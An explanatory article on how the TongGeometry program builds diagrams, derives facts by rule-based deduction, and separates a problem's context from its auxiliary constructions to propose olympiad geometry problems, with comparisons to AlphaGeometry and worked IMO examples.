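# How TongGeometry proposes new olympiad geometry problems

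## What TongGeometry is and what makes an olympiad geometry problem

TongGeometry is a computer program that proposes and proves new plane geometry problems at the level of mathematical olympiads, competitions in which top school students write full proofs under a time limit. It also solves problems that people give it. Eight researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University, among them Chi Zhang, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu, built it together over two years. "Tong" is Chinese for "general". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) first described the system in a December 2024 preprint, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*. The peer-reviewed article, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), appeared under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 26 January 2026.

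In the preprint, the developers compare earlier geometry programs to students, who only solve problems, and TongGeometry to a coach, who also finds and presents theorems. That is a high bar, because a program that knows the rules of geometry can generate true statements almost endlessly, and a coach has to recognize the very few that are worth a student's time. How well a machine can do this depends on what olympiads require of a problem and how they select them.

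### How a problem reaches a contest

The best-known olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Romania hosted the first in 1959, and seven countries took part. IMO (2026) announced 685 contestants from 119 countries for the Shanghai edition of July 2026, a record. Contestants get six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and no calculators. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each is worth seven points, and contestants must give a complete proof to earn full marks. By custom, the problems get harder in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so most contestants fail the third problem of each day.

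Those six problems start as proposals from the participating countries. Under IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), every country except the host may submit up to six, with solutions. Proposals must be new, which rules out any problem already used in or suggested for another competition. A Problem Selection Committee appointed by the host narrows the proposals to a shortlist, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders, picks the six. For 2026, the deadline for proposals was 17 April, the leaders received the shortlist on 10 July, and the contest began on 15 July. Problem 2 that year, a classical triangle geometry problem, came from Ukraine, according to the paper published by IMO (2026).

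*Looking back on the Problem Selection Committee* (2023), written by a member of that year's committee, reports that countries sent in around 160 problems, the committee kept about 30, and the Jury chose six, or roughly one proposal in 27. Problems were rejected not only for poor quality. The committee removed every combinatorics problem that relied on König's theorem or Hall's marriage theorem, two results about pairing things off, because students who had never met them would be at a disadvantage. It also wanted a spread of easy, medium and hard problems in each subject, so a good problem could be rejected for its difficulty. The Jury struck out many shortlisted problems because someone remembered a similar one. The makers of a problem-generating program cannot fully check for this, because they can search a database of old contests but not the memories of some 200 team leaders and their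 observers.

National and private contests run smaller versions of the same process. One of them, the United States Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), received some of the ten problems that TongGeometry's developers submitted to competitions. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, described how the contest chooses its problems in *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes* (posted as vEnhance, 2020). The organisers put some 20 to 30 proposals into a packet, in random order, and between 10 and 25 volunteers try them over several weeks. Each volunteer rates a problem's difficulty on the IMO scale and its quality as "Unsuitable", "Mediocre", "Acceptable", "Nice" or "Excellent". Chen converts the quality ratings to −0.75, −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5. The widest gap is between "Acceptable" and "Nice", so a problem needs more than an absence of faults to earn a positive score. Written comments count for more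 than the averages, and a new group of five to ten people sits the draft paper before it becomes final.

USEMO accepts proposals from anyone, which is how a machine's problems could get in. USEMO (2025) asks proposers for a full solution and the names of everyone who has already seen the problem. It also says that the contest is nearly always short of easy problems and of problems in algebra and number theory. Geometry is not on that list, so a hard geometry problem, whether from a person or a machine, competes with many others.

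### What selectors look for

People who choose olympiad problems agree surprisingly closely on what they want. Dylan (2024) catalogued 21 years of IMO problems while training the Singapore team. Drawing on that catalogue in *Musings about the IMO*, he writes that a child should be able to understand the set-up, and that a bright student should be able to invent whatever the solution needs, with minimal theory. Problems 1 and 4 often need one idea and problems 2 and 5 often need two, and much of the difficulty of the two-idea problems is finding the intermediate step between the ideas. Soifer, who founded the Colorado Mathematical Olympiad, avoids problems that need long calculation, because students who see such a solution can feel excused for missing it. He wants solutions that are hard to discover but easy to see once shown, so that students ask how they could have missed them.

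Contestants have similar tastes. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48 participants at the 2024 IMO, who each rated four past problems and ticked reasons for their ratings. The three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution.

In geometry, elegance often means symmetry. For example, if every point on B's side of a figure built on triangle ABC has a partner on C's side, swapping the letters B and C throughout leaves the figure's description unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call some form of symmetry "typically essential" to a good olympiad problem. Their other criteria, which would suit Dylan or Soifer, are a deceptively simple statement and a solution that requires basic knowledge but exceptional ingenuity. Chi Zhang told China Daily (2026)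 that a problem has aesthetic value when it is far harder to prove than to construct.

That criterion appeals to a programmer because a machine can count the steps in drawing a figure and the steps in proving something about it, and can check whether two halves of a figure match. Nobody has a formula for "Nice", and difficulty is a poor substitute. In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked 63 online participants to rate easier American contest problems for interest and difficulty. Within one person's ratings, the squared correlation between the two averaged 0.47, so difficulty accounted for a little under half of the variation in interest. Those raters were not olympiad selectors, but the result is a reason to doubt any generator that looks only for hard theorems.

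### Synthetic proofs and auxiliary constructions

The geometry proofs that olympiad selectors admire are mostly synthetic. A synthetic proof argues from the figure, using equal angles, congruent triangles, parallel lines and points on a common circle rather than coordinates. The standard school example is the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

The three angles of a triangle ABC sit at different corners, and nothing in the figure brings them together. So we draw the line through A parallel to BC, and mark a point D on it on B's side of A and a point E on C's side. Angle DAB equals angle ABC because they are alternate angles between parallel lines, on opposite sides of AB. For the same reason, angle EAC equals angle ACB. Angles DAB, BAC and EAC lie side by side at A and together fill the straight line DE, so the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

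The angle-sum theorem concerns a triangle and contains no parallel line, so the solver has to add one. Geometers call such an addition an auxiliary construction, meaning a point, line or circle that the proof uses but the problem doesn't include. The angle-sum proof needs only one added line, and each step after it is routine. Olympiad problems can require several additions, and finding them usually takes the most ingenuity, since a figure allows infinitely many and almost all of them don't help.

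Auxiliary constructions also explain how people compose geometry problems. In *Writing Olympiad Geometry Problems*, Chen (2015) described his method as "build up, then tear down" and worked through an example that later appeared in a US team selection test. He drew a triangle ABC with its incircle, the circle that touches all three sides, and let D, E and F be the points where it touches BC, CA and AB. He added the point T where another circle, outside the triangle, touches BC. Then he drew the circle with diameter DT, whose centre is the midpoint M of BC. He found little of interest until he drew the bisector of angle A, which seemed to cut the new circle at a point P on the line DE.

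Chen had no idea why. He first showed that the coincidence was equivalent to a certain angle being a right angle, and after another half hour he found a proof, which needed one more point, the midpoint of AB. To simplify the problem, he then removed the midpoint of AB, which only the proof used. He also removed T and its circle, since the condition MD = MP places P at the right distance from M without them. Finally, he asked contestants to prove that the angle was right, which let him drop the line through D, P and E. The final statement was short, and contestants would have to rediscover its origins.

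Seen this way, proposing a problem is the reverse of solving one. The proposer starts with the complete figure and decides what to erase, and the solver has to draw it back in. A program that could build figures, find what is true in them and work out which parts only the proof needs would be following Chen's method, except for the last and most human step, in which he picked the version he liked best.

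### Why geometry suits a machine

Geometry lends itself to this treatment better than most of mathematics, because a program can test a guess before anyone tries to prove it. A computer stores a figure as a list of coordinates. To ask whether three points lie on one line, it evaluates

(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

and checks whether the answer is zero, give or take rounding error. One figure can mislead. In an isosceles triangle the centres of the inscribed and circumscribed circles and the centre of gravity all lie on one line; make the sides unequal and the first of them leaves it. So the program moves the corners at random and tests again, as Chen does when he perturbs his diagrams by hand. An expression like the one above, if it is not zero for every triangle, is zero only for rare ones. A few random triangles will expose nearly every false conjecture.

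Passing the test is strong evidence but not proof. GeoGen, an earlier program by Patrik Bak, works this way, drawing random figures and reporting what appears to hold in them. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a theorem guesser because it cannot make the auxiliary constructions that a rigorous proof needs and leaves the proving largely to people. GeoGen proposed olympiad geometry problems before TongGeometry did, so the contrast that The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) drew between TongGeometry and existing models "confined to problem-solving" needs qualifying. TongGeometry adds its own proof for each problem it proposes.

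A machine can prove a geometry theorem in two main ways. The algebraic method, developed by the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsun, turns each given condition and the desired conclusion into polynomial equations in the coordinates. The program divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the conditions, one after another. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate figures such as a triangle squashed flat. In principle, Wu's method can check any geometric statement of equality without needing a clever extra line in the figure. But it can take enormous amounts of time and memory, and its pages of algebra have little visible connection with the figure. The rule-based method imitates a synthetic proof. The program applies rules, such as the one about alternate angles, to the given conditions and the facts it has already derived until it reaches the goal.

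Wu's method is hard to beat for checking whether a statement is true, but it gives too little information for proposing a problem. A contest problem needs a proof that a student could find, and the proposer needs to know which points that proof uses, because those are the candidates for erasing. A rule-based proof lists these points step by step. However, a rule-based program can get stuck. In the triangle above, there are no alternate angles to compare without the parallel line, so the program can't apply the rule and stops unless something else suggests the line.

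TongGeometry's developers measured it against AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind solver published in *Nature* in January 2024. To build AlphaGeometry, Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, paired a rule-based deduction engine with a language model, a neural network that predicts text. They trained the model from scratch on millions of machine-generated theorems and proofs. The engine draws conclusions until it can draw no more, and the language model then proposes an auxiliary construction for the engine to use.

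## How the system draws a diagram and derives what is true in it

TongGeometry starts from a blank canvas and makes one addition at a time, such as the midpoint of a side or the point where two lines cross. It works out what has become true after each addition before making another. AlphaGeometry, by contrast, draws a whole random figure and then runs its rules on it. In TongGeometry, each addition is called an action, and each true statement the program derives is called a fact.

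Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO is a good example because Zhang and colleagues printed two complete machine proofs of it. In triangle ABC, AB < AC < BC, and the incircle has centre I. X is the point on BC (other than C) from which a line parallel to AC touches the incircle, and Y is the point on BC (other than B) from which a line parallel to AB touches it. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants had to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

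The proofs also use the points E and F, where the incircle touches AC and AB, and the points e and f directly opposite them on the incircle. The rules cannot derive the goal until one more point, Z, is added to the figure.

### One action

In one of the two proofs, the action ExtendEqual(A, I) extends segment AI beyond I by its own length to a new point Z. The program calculates Z's coordinates by doubling those of I and subtracting those of A. By construction, AI equals IZ, and A, I and Z lie on one line. These are the seed facts, which the program adds directly to its deductive database, where it stores facts and applies geometric rules to them.

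The other proof constructs the same point with a different action, IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f), which puts Z where lines Xe and Yf cross. The seed facts are now that Z lies on Xe and on Yf, and the program has to prove what ExtendEqual supplied as seed facts. At line 21 of the proof it shows that A, I and Z are collinear, and at line 26 that AI equals IZ. The ExtendEqual proof starts from those two facts and needs 20 lines to establish that Z lies on both Yf and Xe. Z has the same coordinates either way, so the drawing alone can't show which facts were seeds and which had to be proved.

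Once the program has applied the rules, though, both routes lead to the same figure with the same key facts about Z. What the program can draw next depends on the current figure, not on the order in which it drew the parts. Mathematicians call a process with this property a Markov process. Here the state is the diagram with its facts, and an action leads from one state to the next. A program can therefore save an unfinished diagram and continue from it later without replaying the earlier steps.

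The number of possible actions at each state is also finite, because an action consists of a type of construction and the existing points to apply it to, but it is large. Ten points with no three on a line determine 45 lines, and 630 pairs of those lines don't already meet at one of the ten points, so intersecting two lines alone gives hundreds of options. Many options remain after the program discards the invalid ones.

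### Ten kinds of fact

TongGeometry can record ten kinds of fact. The examples below all hold in the completed figure for the IMO problem.

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Collinear points | Y, f and Z lie on one line |
| Concyclic points | C, P, Y and Z lie on one circle |
| Congruent segments | AI = IZ |
| Midpoint | I is the midpoint of AZ |
| Parallel lines | Xe is parallel to AC |
| Perpendicular lines | AE is perpendicular to EI |
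| Equal angles | angle KIL = angle XPY |
| Equal ratios | AB : AL = AZ : AI |
| Similar triangles | ABZ and ALI |
| Congruent triangles | AFI and ZfI |

The relations on this short list are enough to express others, such as tangency. A line is tangent to a circle if it is perpendicular to the radius at the point where they meet. Three lines pass through one point if the intersection of two of them is collinear with two points on the third.

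### Rules that run until nothing new follows

A rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". The program applies its rules to the facts it has, adds any new facts they yield, and repeats with the larger collection. This process, called forward chaining, has to stop because a finite set of points allows only finitely many facts of ten kinds. Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described the deductive database method in 2000, and both TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry build on it.

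The ExtendEqual proof starts with the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them in one equal those in the other. AI equals IZ, and FI equals If because both are radii of the incircle. Angles AIF and ZIf are equal because they are opposite each other where two lines cross. So triangles AFI and ZfI are congruent. This gives new equal angles, which imply at line 19 that Y, f and Z lie on one line. The same steps on the other side of the figure show that X, e and Z lie on one line.

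With these lines in place, equal angles at C and Z show that C, P, Y and Z lie on a circle, and equal angles at B and Z show the same for B, P, X and Z. K is halfway from A to C and I is halfway from A to Z, so triangle AKI is a half-size copy of ACZ. Likewise, triangle ALI is a half-size copy of ABZ. The program combines the angles from the circles with those from the half-size triangles and reaches the goal at line 33.

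When TongGeometry proposes problems, it has no goal to stop at, so it applies its rules until they produce nothing new. With a slow engine, this would be impractical over millions of diagrams. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the original AlphaGeometry's worst-case time to search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, so twice as many points could mean 256 times the work. AlphaGeometry2 instead computes a code for the shape of every triangle and looks for repeated codes. This and other changes, including a rewrite in a faster programming language, cut the average running time on 25 IMO problems that the rules can't solve alone from nearly 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds.

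The drawing can also save time. *Aristotle* (2025) describes an engine called Yuclid that first uses the coordinates to find every rule whose conditions and conclusion hold numerically, then tries to derive those conditions.

### Classes instead of pairs

A program can save work by sorting things into equivalence classes, groups whose members are all equal in some respect. AlphaGeometry does this by linking equal things to a shared node, as Trinh and colleagues explain. In the IMO problem, for example, suppose a database has one class of congruent triangles containing AFI and ZfI and another containing AEI and ZeI. The ExtendEqual proof finds these two pairs in its first two lines. Triangles AFI and AEI are mirror images in the line AI. Once the program establishes that they are congruent, it merges the two classes and so records all four triangles as congruent to one another.

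Four triangles form six pairs. The system derived three of them from rules, and the merger added the other three. One of the added pairs, AEI and ZfI, is the congruence that the other proof uses to show that AI equals IZ. The work saved grows quickly with the size of the class. A class of 20 triangles represents 190 pairs, and a program that stored them separately would have to derive each one and then test rules against it.

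TongGeometry's published proofs express collinearity as an equality between lines and concyclicity as an equality between circles. To record that Y, f and Z are collinear, the program writes that the line through Y and f equals the line through Z and f. Four points are concyclic if the circle through three of them equals the circle through a different three. After line 19 of the proof, any angle with Yf as a side is also an angle with Zf as a side, and the proof uses this in line 21.

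### Full angles

Merging two lines carries over easily to angles because TongGeometry measures angles between lines, whereas school geometry measures them between rays. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor*, give the usual definition of the full angle ∠[u, v] as the directed angle from line u to line v, modulo π. This is the anticlockwise turn that makes u parallel to v, and turns that differ by a multiple of 180 degrees count as the same. Reversing the order of the lines changes the sign.

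Full angles remove a common need to split geometry proofs into cases. If four points C, P, Y and Z lie on a circle, the ordinary angles PCY and PZY are equal when C and Z are on the same side of PY, and add up to 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. A program working with ordinary angles needs a rule for each case and a way to tell which applies. With full angles, ∠[PC, CY] = ∠[PZ, ZY] in both cases, so one rule is enough.

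Full angles simplify the IMO problem. The goal was to prove that KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees, but 180 degrees is the same as zero for full angles, so KIL equals minus YPX, which is XPY. The goal becomes an equality between two angles, which is one of the ten kinds of fact. Chervonyi and colleagues count this problem among those that the original AlphaGeometry language couldn't express because they involve sums of angles or lengths, and added new kinds of statement to handle such problems.

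But full angles also lose information. Any two crossing lines have two bisectors, one internal and one external, and full angles alone can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues ran into this in a 1978 IMO problem, where they had to show that a point H is the incentre of a triangle ABC. Their full-angle proof reaches ∠[HB, BA] + ∠[HB, CB] = 0, which means that HB makes equal and opposite angles with the two sides at B. The external bisector would also satisfy this equation, so they rely on the figure, which shows H inside the triangle, to conclude that H is the incentre.

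### Chasing angles by looking up sides

Much of an olympiad solution is angle chasing, in which the solver moves from one equal angle to another to connect two distant parts of the figure. AlphaGeometry has a separate algebra component for this. In Trinh and colleagues' description, the program gives every line a variable for its direction, so an equality of two angles becomes an equation of the form a − b = c − d. It puts these equations into a matrix and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. The program alternates between this algebra and its geometric rules, passing new facts each way, until neither produces new facts.

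Zhang and colleagues use only a deductive database, and the angle chasing in their printed proofs combines equalities that share a side. For example, suppose angle ABC equals angle CDE. Written with full angles, this is ∠[AB, BC] = ∠[CD, DE], a fact about four lines, and a program can look up what else it has recorded about them. If it finds that AB and CD are parallel, then BC and DE are also parallel, because they make equal angles with parallel lines. If it finds another pair of equal angles, one starting at BC and the other at DE, it can add each to the adjacent angle in the first pair to get a new pair of equal angles. Neither step requires solving a system of equations.

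The IMO proof ends with a join of this kind. By line 32 the program has derived two equalities:

∠[AI, IK] = ∠[PY, YX]

∠[AI, IL] = ∠[PX, XY]

The angles on the left share the side AI, and those on the right share the side XY. Removing the shared sides leaves the angle from IK to IL on the left and the angle from PX to PY on the right. These are KIL and XPY, the two angles in the goal.

Elimination is the more powerful method in principle, because it finds every linear consequence of the equations, however many it has to combine. Trinh and colleagues work through a small case with a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d among the equations, from which the program concludes that b = d. Both b and d are halfway between a and c, and getting from there to b = d takes a division by two, which joining angles at a common side never performs. A lookup engine would need a special rule about bisectors. (For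 directions of lines, the division isn't quite safe either. Two lines at right angles both lie halfway between a and c, and only the figure can show whether b and d are the same one.)

TongGeometry seems to have lost little by using lookups instead of a separate algebra component. Without a language model, its rules solved 18 of 30 IMO problems, while AlphaGeometry's rules and algebra together solved 14. The two engines differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that lookups are better, but an engine evidently doesn't need separate algebra to do well on these problems.

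### What the drawing decides

Several steps so far have relied on where a point lies. A well-known false proof that every triangle is isosceles shows how much can depend on this. In a triangle ABC, let O be the point where the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC, and let R and Q be the feet of the perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC. The triangles AOR and AOQ are congruent, so AR equals AQ and OR equals OQ. Since O is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, OB equals OC. The right-angled triangles OBR and OCQ are therefore congruent too, so RB equals QC. Adding AR to RB and AQ to QC then seems to show that AB equals AC.

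The proof is correct up to the addition. In an accurate drawing of a triangle with unequal sides, O falls outside the triangle, and one of the two perpendiculars lands on the extension of its side. People believe the proof because they sketch O inside the triangle. If AB is 4 and AC is 6, then R and Q are both 5 from A, and RB and QC are both 1. Q lies between A and C, so AC is 5 + 1, but R lies beyond B, so AB is 5 − 1.

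A program can use coordinates instead of a sketch to check which of three points on a line is in the middle, a relation called betweenness, and which side of a line a point is on. A rule that adds AR to RB can then be limited to figures in which R lies between A and B. Here the coordinates show that R doesn't, so the rule doesn't apply and the false proof can't continue.

This makes the proof less formally rigorous, because part of the argument then rests on one drawing. For example, at line 27 of TongGeometry's IntersectLineLine proof, the program concludes that I is the midpoint of AZ because AI equals IZ and the three points are collinear. Those two facts would also be true if Z were the same point as A. The drawing rules that out, since Z is on the far side of I, but the printed proof has no line about it. A complete argument would have to show that A and Z differ in every triangle the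 problem allows.

AlphaGeometry2 makes this kind of dependence explicit by including statements in its proofs that two points are distinct, that one length is less than another, or that two triples of points run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. These statements are still checked on a diagram, but a reader can see where the proof relies on them and test them separately.

By contest standards the gap may not matter much. A gold medallist from the 2024 IMO judged both of TongGeometry's proofs correct. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every inference from axioms, would accept neither without a derivation of the missing steps. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. During its development, Lean's library had so little on incircles and congruence that many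 olympiad geometry problems were impractical even to state. Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 for the 2024 IMO geometry problem instead. TongGeometry's developers accepted weaker guarantees to get a language in which a program could draw and examine contest figures in bulk.

### What the language can't state

TongGeometry's language can express at least three quarters of the non-combinatorial geometry problems from the IMOs since 2000. Trinh and colleagues drew the 30 problems of the IMO-AG-30 test set from those IMOs, and Zhang and colleagues translated all of them into TongGeometry's language. These 30 are the problems that AlphaGeometry's language can express, and they make up 75% of the non-combinatorial geometry problems from those years. TongGeometry's language can also express the 2024 problem, which the original AlphaGeometry language can't.

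The share of problems a language can express depends on which problems are counted. Chervonyi and colleagues count all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including inequalities and three-dimensional problems, and report that the original AlphaGeometry language can express 66% of them and the AlphaGeometry2 language 88%.

The ten kinds of fact limit which problems TongGeometry can express. They can state that two lengths are equal but not that one is greater, which excludes geometric inequalities. They also can't state that two lengths add up to a third, or ask for the size of an angle. Because they describe a fixed figure, they exclude locus problems, which ask what path one point traces as another moves, and problems about n points where n can be any whole number. AlphaGeometry2 has added statements for sums, for unknown angles and ratios, and for 11 types of locus. Like TongGeometry,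 it still can't handle inequalities, three-dimensional figures or problems with arbitrarily many points.

These gaps would keep a solver from attempting a few problems, but they also limit what TongGeometry can propose, since it can't pose a question whose conclusion it has no way to record. It has no kind of fact for betweenness either. Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO required a point P to lie between B and C. Trinh and colleagues' translation for AlphaGeometry kept only the condition that P, B and C are collinear, and TongGeometry would have to do the same with its ten kinds of fact.

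The need to build figures step by step is a subtler restriction. People often define a point by a condition it has to meet and leave the solver to work out where it is. The 2024 problem defines X this way, requiring only that a certain line through X touch the incircle. To draw X, someone first has to notice that the line touches the incircle at e, opposite E. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people often hide simple constructions behind such conditions, and that this makes problems harder. Chen did the same when he replaced a circle with the condition MD = MP. A program that states a problem as a sequence of constructions tells the solver how to draw the figure, so a person has to rewrite the statement to hide those steps.

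## How a true fact is recognised as a problem

Once the rules yield no new conclusions, TongGeometry has a figure and a long list of facts about it. Most of these facts would make useless problems, because they restate how the program drew the figure or follow from the drawing steps in a step or two. To find the few worth keeping, the program compares two sets of actions for each fact.

The construction sequence is the fewest actions needed to draw everything the fact mentions. The proof sequence is the actions needed to draw everything used in the recorded proof of the fact. If Con(f) and Prf(f) are these two sets for a fact f, then f counts as a problem when

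Con(f) ⊊ Prf(f).

In words, the construction sequence is a proper subset of the proof sequence: the proof uses the whole of the figure that the fact needs, and something more. The extra actions are the auxiliaries:

Aux(f) = Prf(f) ∖ Con(f).

This gives the program the three parts of a problem: the context Con(f), which the contestant receives; the goal, which is the fact f; and the auxiliaries Aux(f), which the contestant has to add. Zhang and colleagues call a context together with its auxiliaries a configuration, and one configuration can yield many goals.

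### The incentre and the median

An example with triangle ABC shows how the test works. D is the midpoint of BC and E is the incentre. F, G and H are the feet of the perpendiculars from E to BC, CA and AB, where the incircle touches the sides. The lines EF and GH meet at I. The fact to prove is that I lies on AD, the median from A.

It is hard to see why this should be true. I comes from the incircle, D comes from the side BC alone, and no triangle or circle in the figure connects them. The line through I parallel to BC, which meets AB at J and CA at K, provides the connection. Scaling from A takes JK to BC, so it also takes the midpoint of JK to the midpoint of BC. If I is the midpoint of JK, it therefore lies on the line through A and the midpoint of BC.

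So we need to show that I is the midpoint of JK. The line EI is perpendicular to BC, and therefore to JK, so angle EIJ is a right angle. Angle EHJ is also a right angle, because H is the foot of the perpendicular from E to AB. H and I therefore lie on the circle with diameter EJ. In the same way, G and I lie on the circle with diameter EK. Angles EJI and EHI are equal because they stand on the same chord EI of the first circle, and angles EKI and EGI are equal for the same reason in the second. EG and EH are radii of the incircle, so triangle EGH is isosceles and its angles at G and H are equal. Hence angles EJI and EKI are equal and triangle EJK is isosceles, so I, the foot of the perpendicular from E to JK, is the midpoint of JK.

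Triangles AJI and ABD have equal angles at J and B because JK is parallel to BC, and AJ : AB = JK : BC = JI : BD. The triangles are therefore similar, so AI and AD make the same angle with AB, and A, I and D are collinear.

If the program records this proof and we label each action by the point it draws, the sets for this fact are

Con(f) = {A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I}

Prf(f) = {A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J, K}

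Aux(f) = {J, K}.

The fact passes. The program can erase J and K, and a contestant has to think of them.

The intermediate result, that I is the midpoint of JK, fails the test by contrast. It mentions J and K, so they belong to its construction sequence, and its proof needs no other points. The set of points in the construction therefore equals the set in the proof. A student might still find the result a decent exercise, since the two circles aren't drawn and have to be noticed. The test checks only whether the rules need another point, so it rejects every problem that is difficult only for other reasons.

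The test also lets through facts that add nothing. Once A, I and D are collinear, angle BAI equals angle BAD, and this equality passes with the same two auxiliaries. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that filters out such restatements by dropping any angle equality that reduces to a statement about parallel or identical lines. It also drops trivialities such as AB = AB.

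### One gap, two tasks

Let Cl(S) be the set of all facts the rules can derive from the figure drawn by a set of actions S. A proposer knows that f is in Cl(Prf(f)) and erases Aux(f). A solver starts with Con(f) and must find a set of actions X such that f is in Cl(Con(f) ∪ X).

This is why one engine can serve for both. It also means that every proposed problem comes with a worked example of how to fill the gap. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) use their generated problems this way, removing the auxiliary constructions and training a language model to put them back. The solver doesn't have to recover the same set, because Aux(f) is one X that works and there may be others, including smaller ones.

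### Tracing a proof backwards

TongGeometry finds the proof sequence by tracing the fact back through its recorded reasons, then the reasons for those reasons, until it reaches seed facts. The proof sequence consists of the actions that supplied those seed facts and any earlier actions those actions depend on.

The first proof of the 2024 IMO problem, which begins with ExtendEqual(A, I), shows how this works. The goal at line 33, that angles KIL and XPY are equal, depends on lines 31 and 32. Line 31 depends on lines 17, 26 and 29. Line 26 traces back to line 19, where Y, f and Z are collinear, and then through lines 13 and 7 to line 1, where triangles AFI and ZfI are congruent. One of the reasons for line 1 is that AI equals IZ, a seed fact of the action that drew Z, so that action belongs to the proof sequence. Every point in the goal can be drawn without Z, so Z is an auxiliary. If TongGeometry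 had drawn this figure while looking for problems, it would have erased Z based on the same trace.

A fact can have many proofs, but TongGeometry stores only the first one it finds. Storing them all would take far more memory over millions of diagrams, and it would make tracing harder because the reasons could be circular. One proof of the IMO problem uses AI = IZ to show that Z lies on Yf, and the other does the reverse. If the database recorded each fact as a reason for the other, a trace could loop between them without reaching a seed fact. A first proof can rest only on facts already in the database, so its trace always ends.

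School geometry is small enough for a generator to store all the deductions available in a figure. *Automatic Synthesis of Geometry Problems for an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2015) describes a generator that stores them as a network. A link in this network can join several premises to one conclusion, as when five facts together establish that two triangles are congruent. The generator then searches the network for problems and can leave out links that a student doesn't want, such as those about similar triangles. TongGeometry stores only one proof per fact, so it would have to derive the facts again to find a proof of a particular kind.

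AlphaGeometry finds its auxiliaries by nearly the same method, which its developers call traceback. It identifies what they call the "dependency difference" between a conclusion and the objects in it. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet. If H is the point where the perpendicular from B to CA meets the perpendicular from C to AB, then HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses the feet of the two perpendiculars, D and E, because they give right angles and therefore circles. D and E aren't needed to state the conclusion, so traceback moves them from the premises into the proof. About 9% of AlphaGeometry's synthetic proofs contained such an auxiliary construction.

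The tracing is difficult because the equivalence classes that save work during deduction don't record why their members are equal. If a class contains a, b, c and d, it shows that a equals d but not which equalities established this. AlphaGeometry therefore records the links within each class and searches for the shortest chain between the two members it needs to connect. Otherwise, a proof could go from a to d through b and c when a direct link existed, and bring in whatever points b and c depended on. For collinear and concyclic points, finding the best set of links would take too long, so the program uses a good set that may not be the best. For algebra, it uses a different method that looks for the smallest set of equations that together give the result.

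AlphaGeometry traces a proof back to individual premises, while TongGeometry compares whole actions. On problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, traceback showed that AlphaGeometry's proof never used the fact that a point O was the midpoint of BC. The theorem held for other positions of O, so AlphaGeometry had found a more general result than the translated problem. Comparing actions would not reveal this, because a single action that drew O as the midpoint would be kept as long as the figure needed O, even if the proof never used the fact that O was the midpoint.

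### Auxiliaries that the proof could do without

A drawback of storing only one proof is that the proof may use a point that another proof avoids, and the subset test would then count that point as an auxiliary.

Suppose that in a triangle ABC, AB is extended beyond B by its own length to P, and AC beyond C by its own length to Q. Then PQ is parallel to BC. Now suppose the midpoints M of AB and N of AC are added. MN is also parallel to BC, a standard school theorem whose proof needs nothing outside the triangle. But the program might first find a proof that uses P and Q. M is a quarter of the way from A to P, and N is a quarter of the way from A to Q, so MN is parallel to PQ and therefore to BC. P and Q would then be in the proof sequence but not in the construction sequence, which contains only the triangle, M and N. The textbook exercise would therefore pass as a problem with two auxiliary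 points.

The shortest proof can mislead in the same way. Zhu and colleagues explain that their engine searches for the shortest proof of a conclusion, which may use a construction that a slightly longer proof could avoid.

TongGeometry runs its rules after every action, which gives some protection against proofs that include unneeded points. Suppose it draws J and K last in the incentre example. It has already applied every rule to the figure without them and failed to show that A, I and D are collinear, so the rules must need something more. The risk remains for points drawn before all the points in the fact were in place, such as P and Q above. AlphaGeometry draws the whole figure before it runs its rules, so any point can end up in a proof that doesn't need it.

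The subset test therefore needs a second check. The program draws the context alone, runs the rules until nothing new follows, and looks for the goal. If the goal is there, the supposed auxiliaries were unnecessary and the fact isn't a problem after all. In the notation above, a real problem must satisfy

f ∉ Cl(Con(f)),

which is a stronger condition than Con(f) ⊊ Prf(f), since it rules out every proof from the context and not just the recorded one.

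If the goal doesn't follow from the context alone, the solver needs some auxiliary points, but perhaps not all of those in the recorded proof. The original AlphaGeometry checked this by discarding every subset of the auxiliary points in turn and rerunning its engine on what remained. Ten auxiliary points have 1,024 subsets, so this method quickly becomes impractical for larger figures.

AlphaGeometry2 tries to remove points one at a time, so ten points take about ten checks. Chervonyi and colleagues explain that the order matters because removing a point makes it impossible to draw any remaining point constructed from it. The program therefore starts with points on which no others depend and works back towards the start of the construction.

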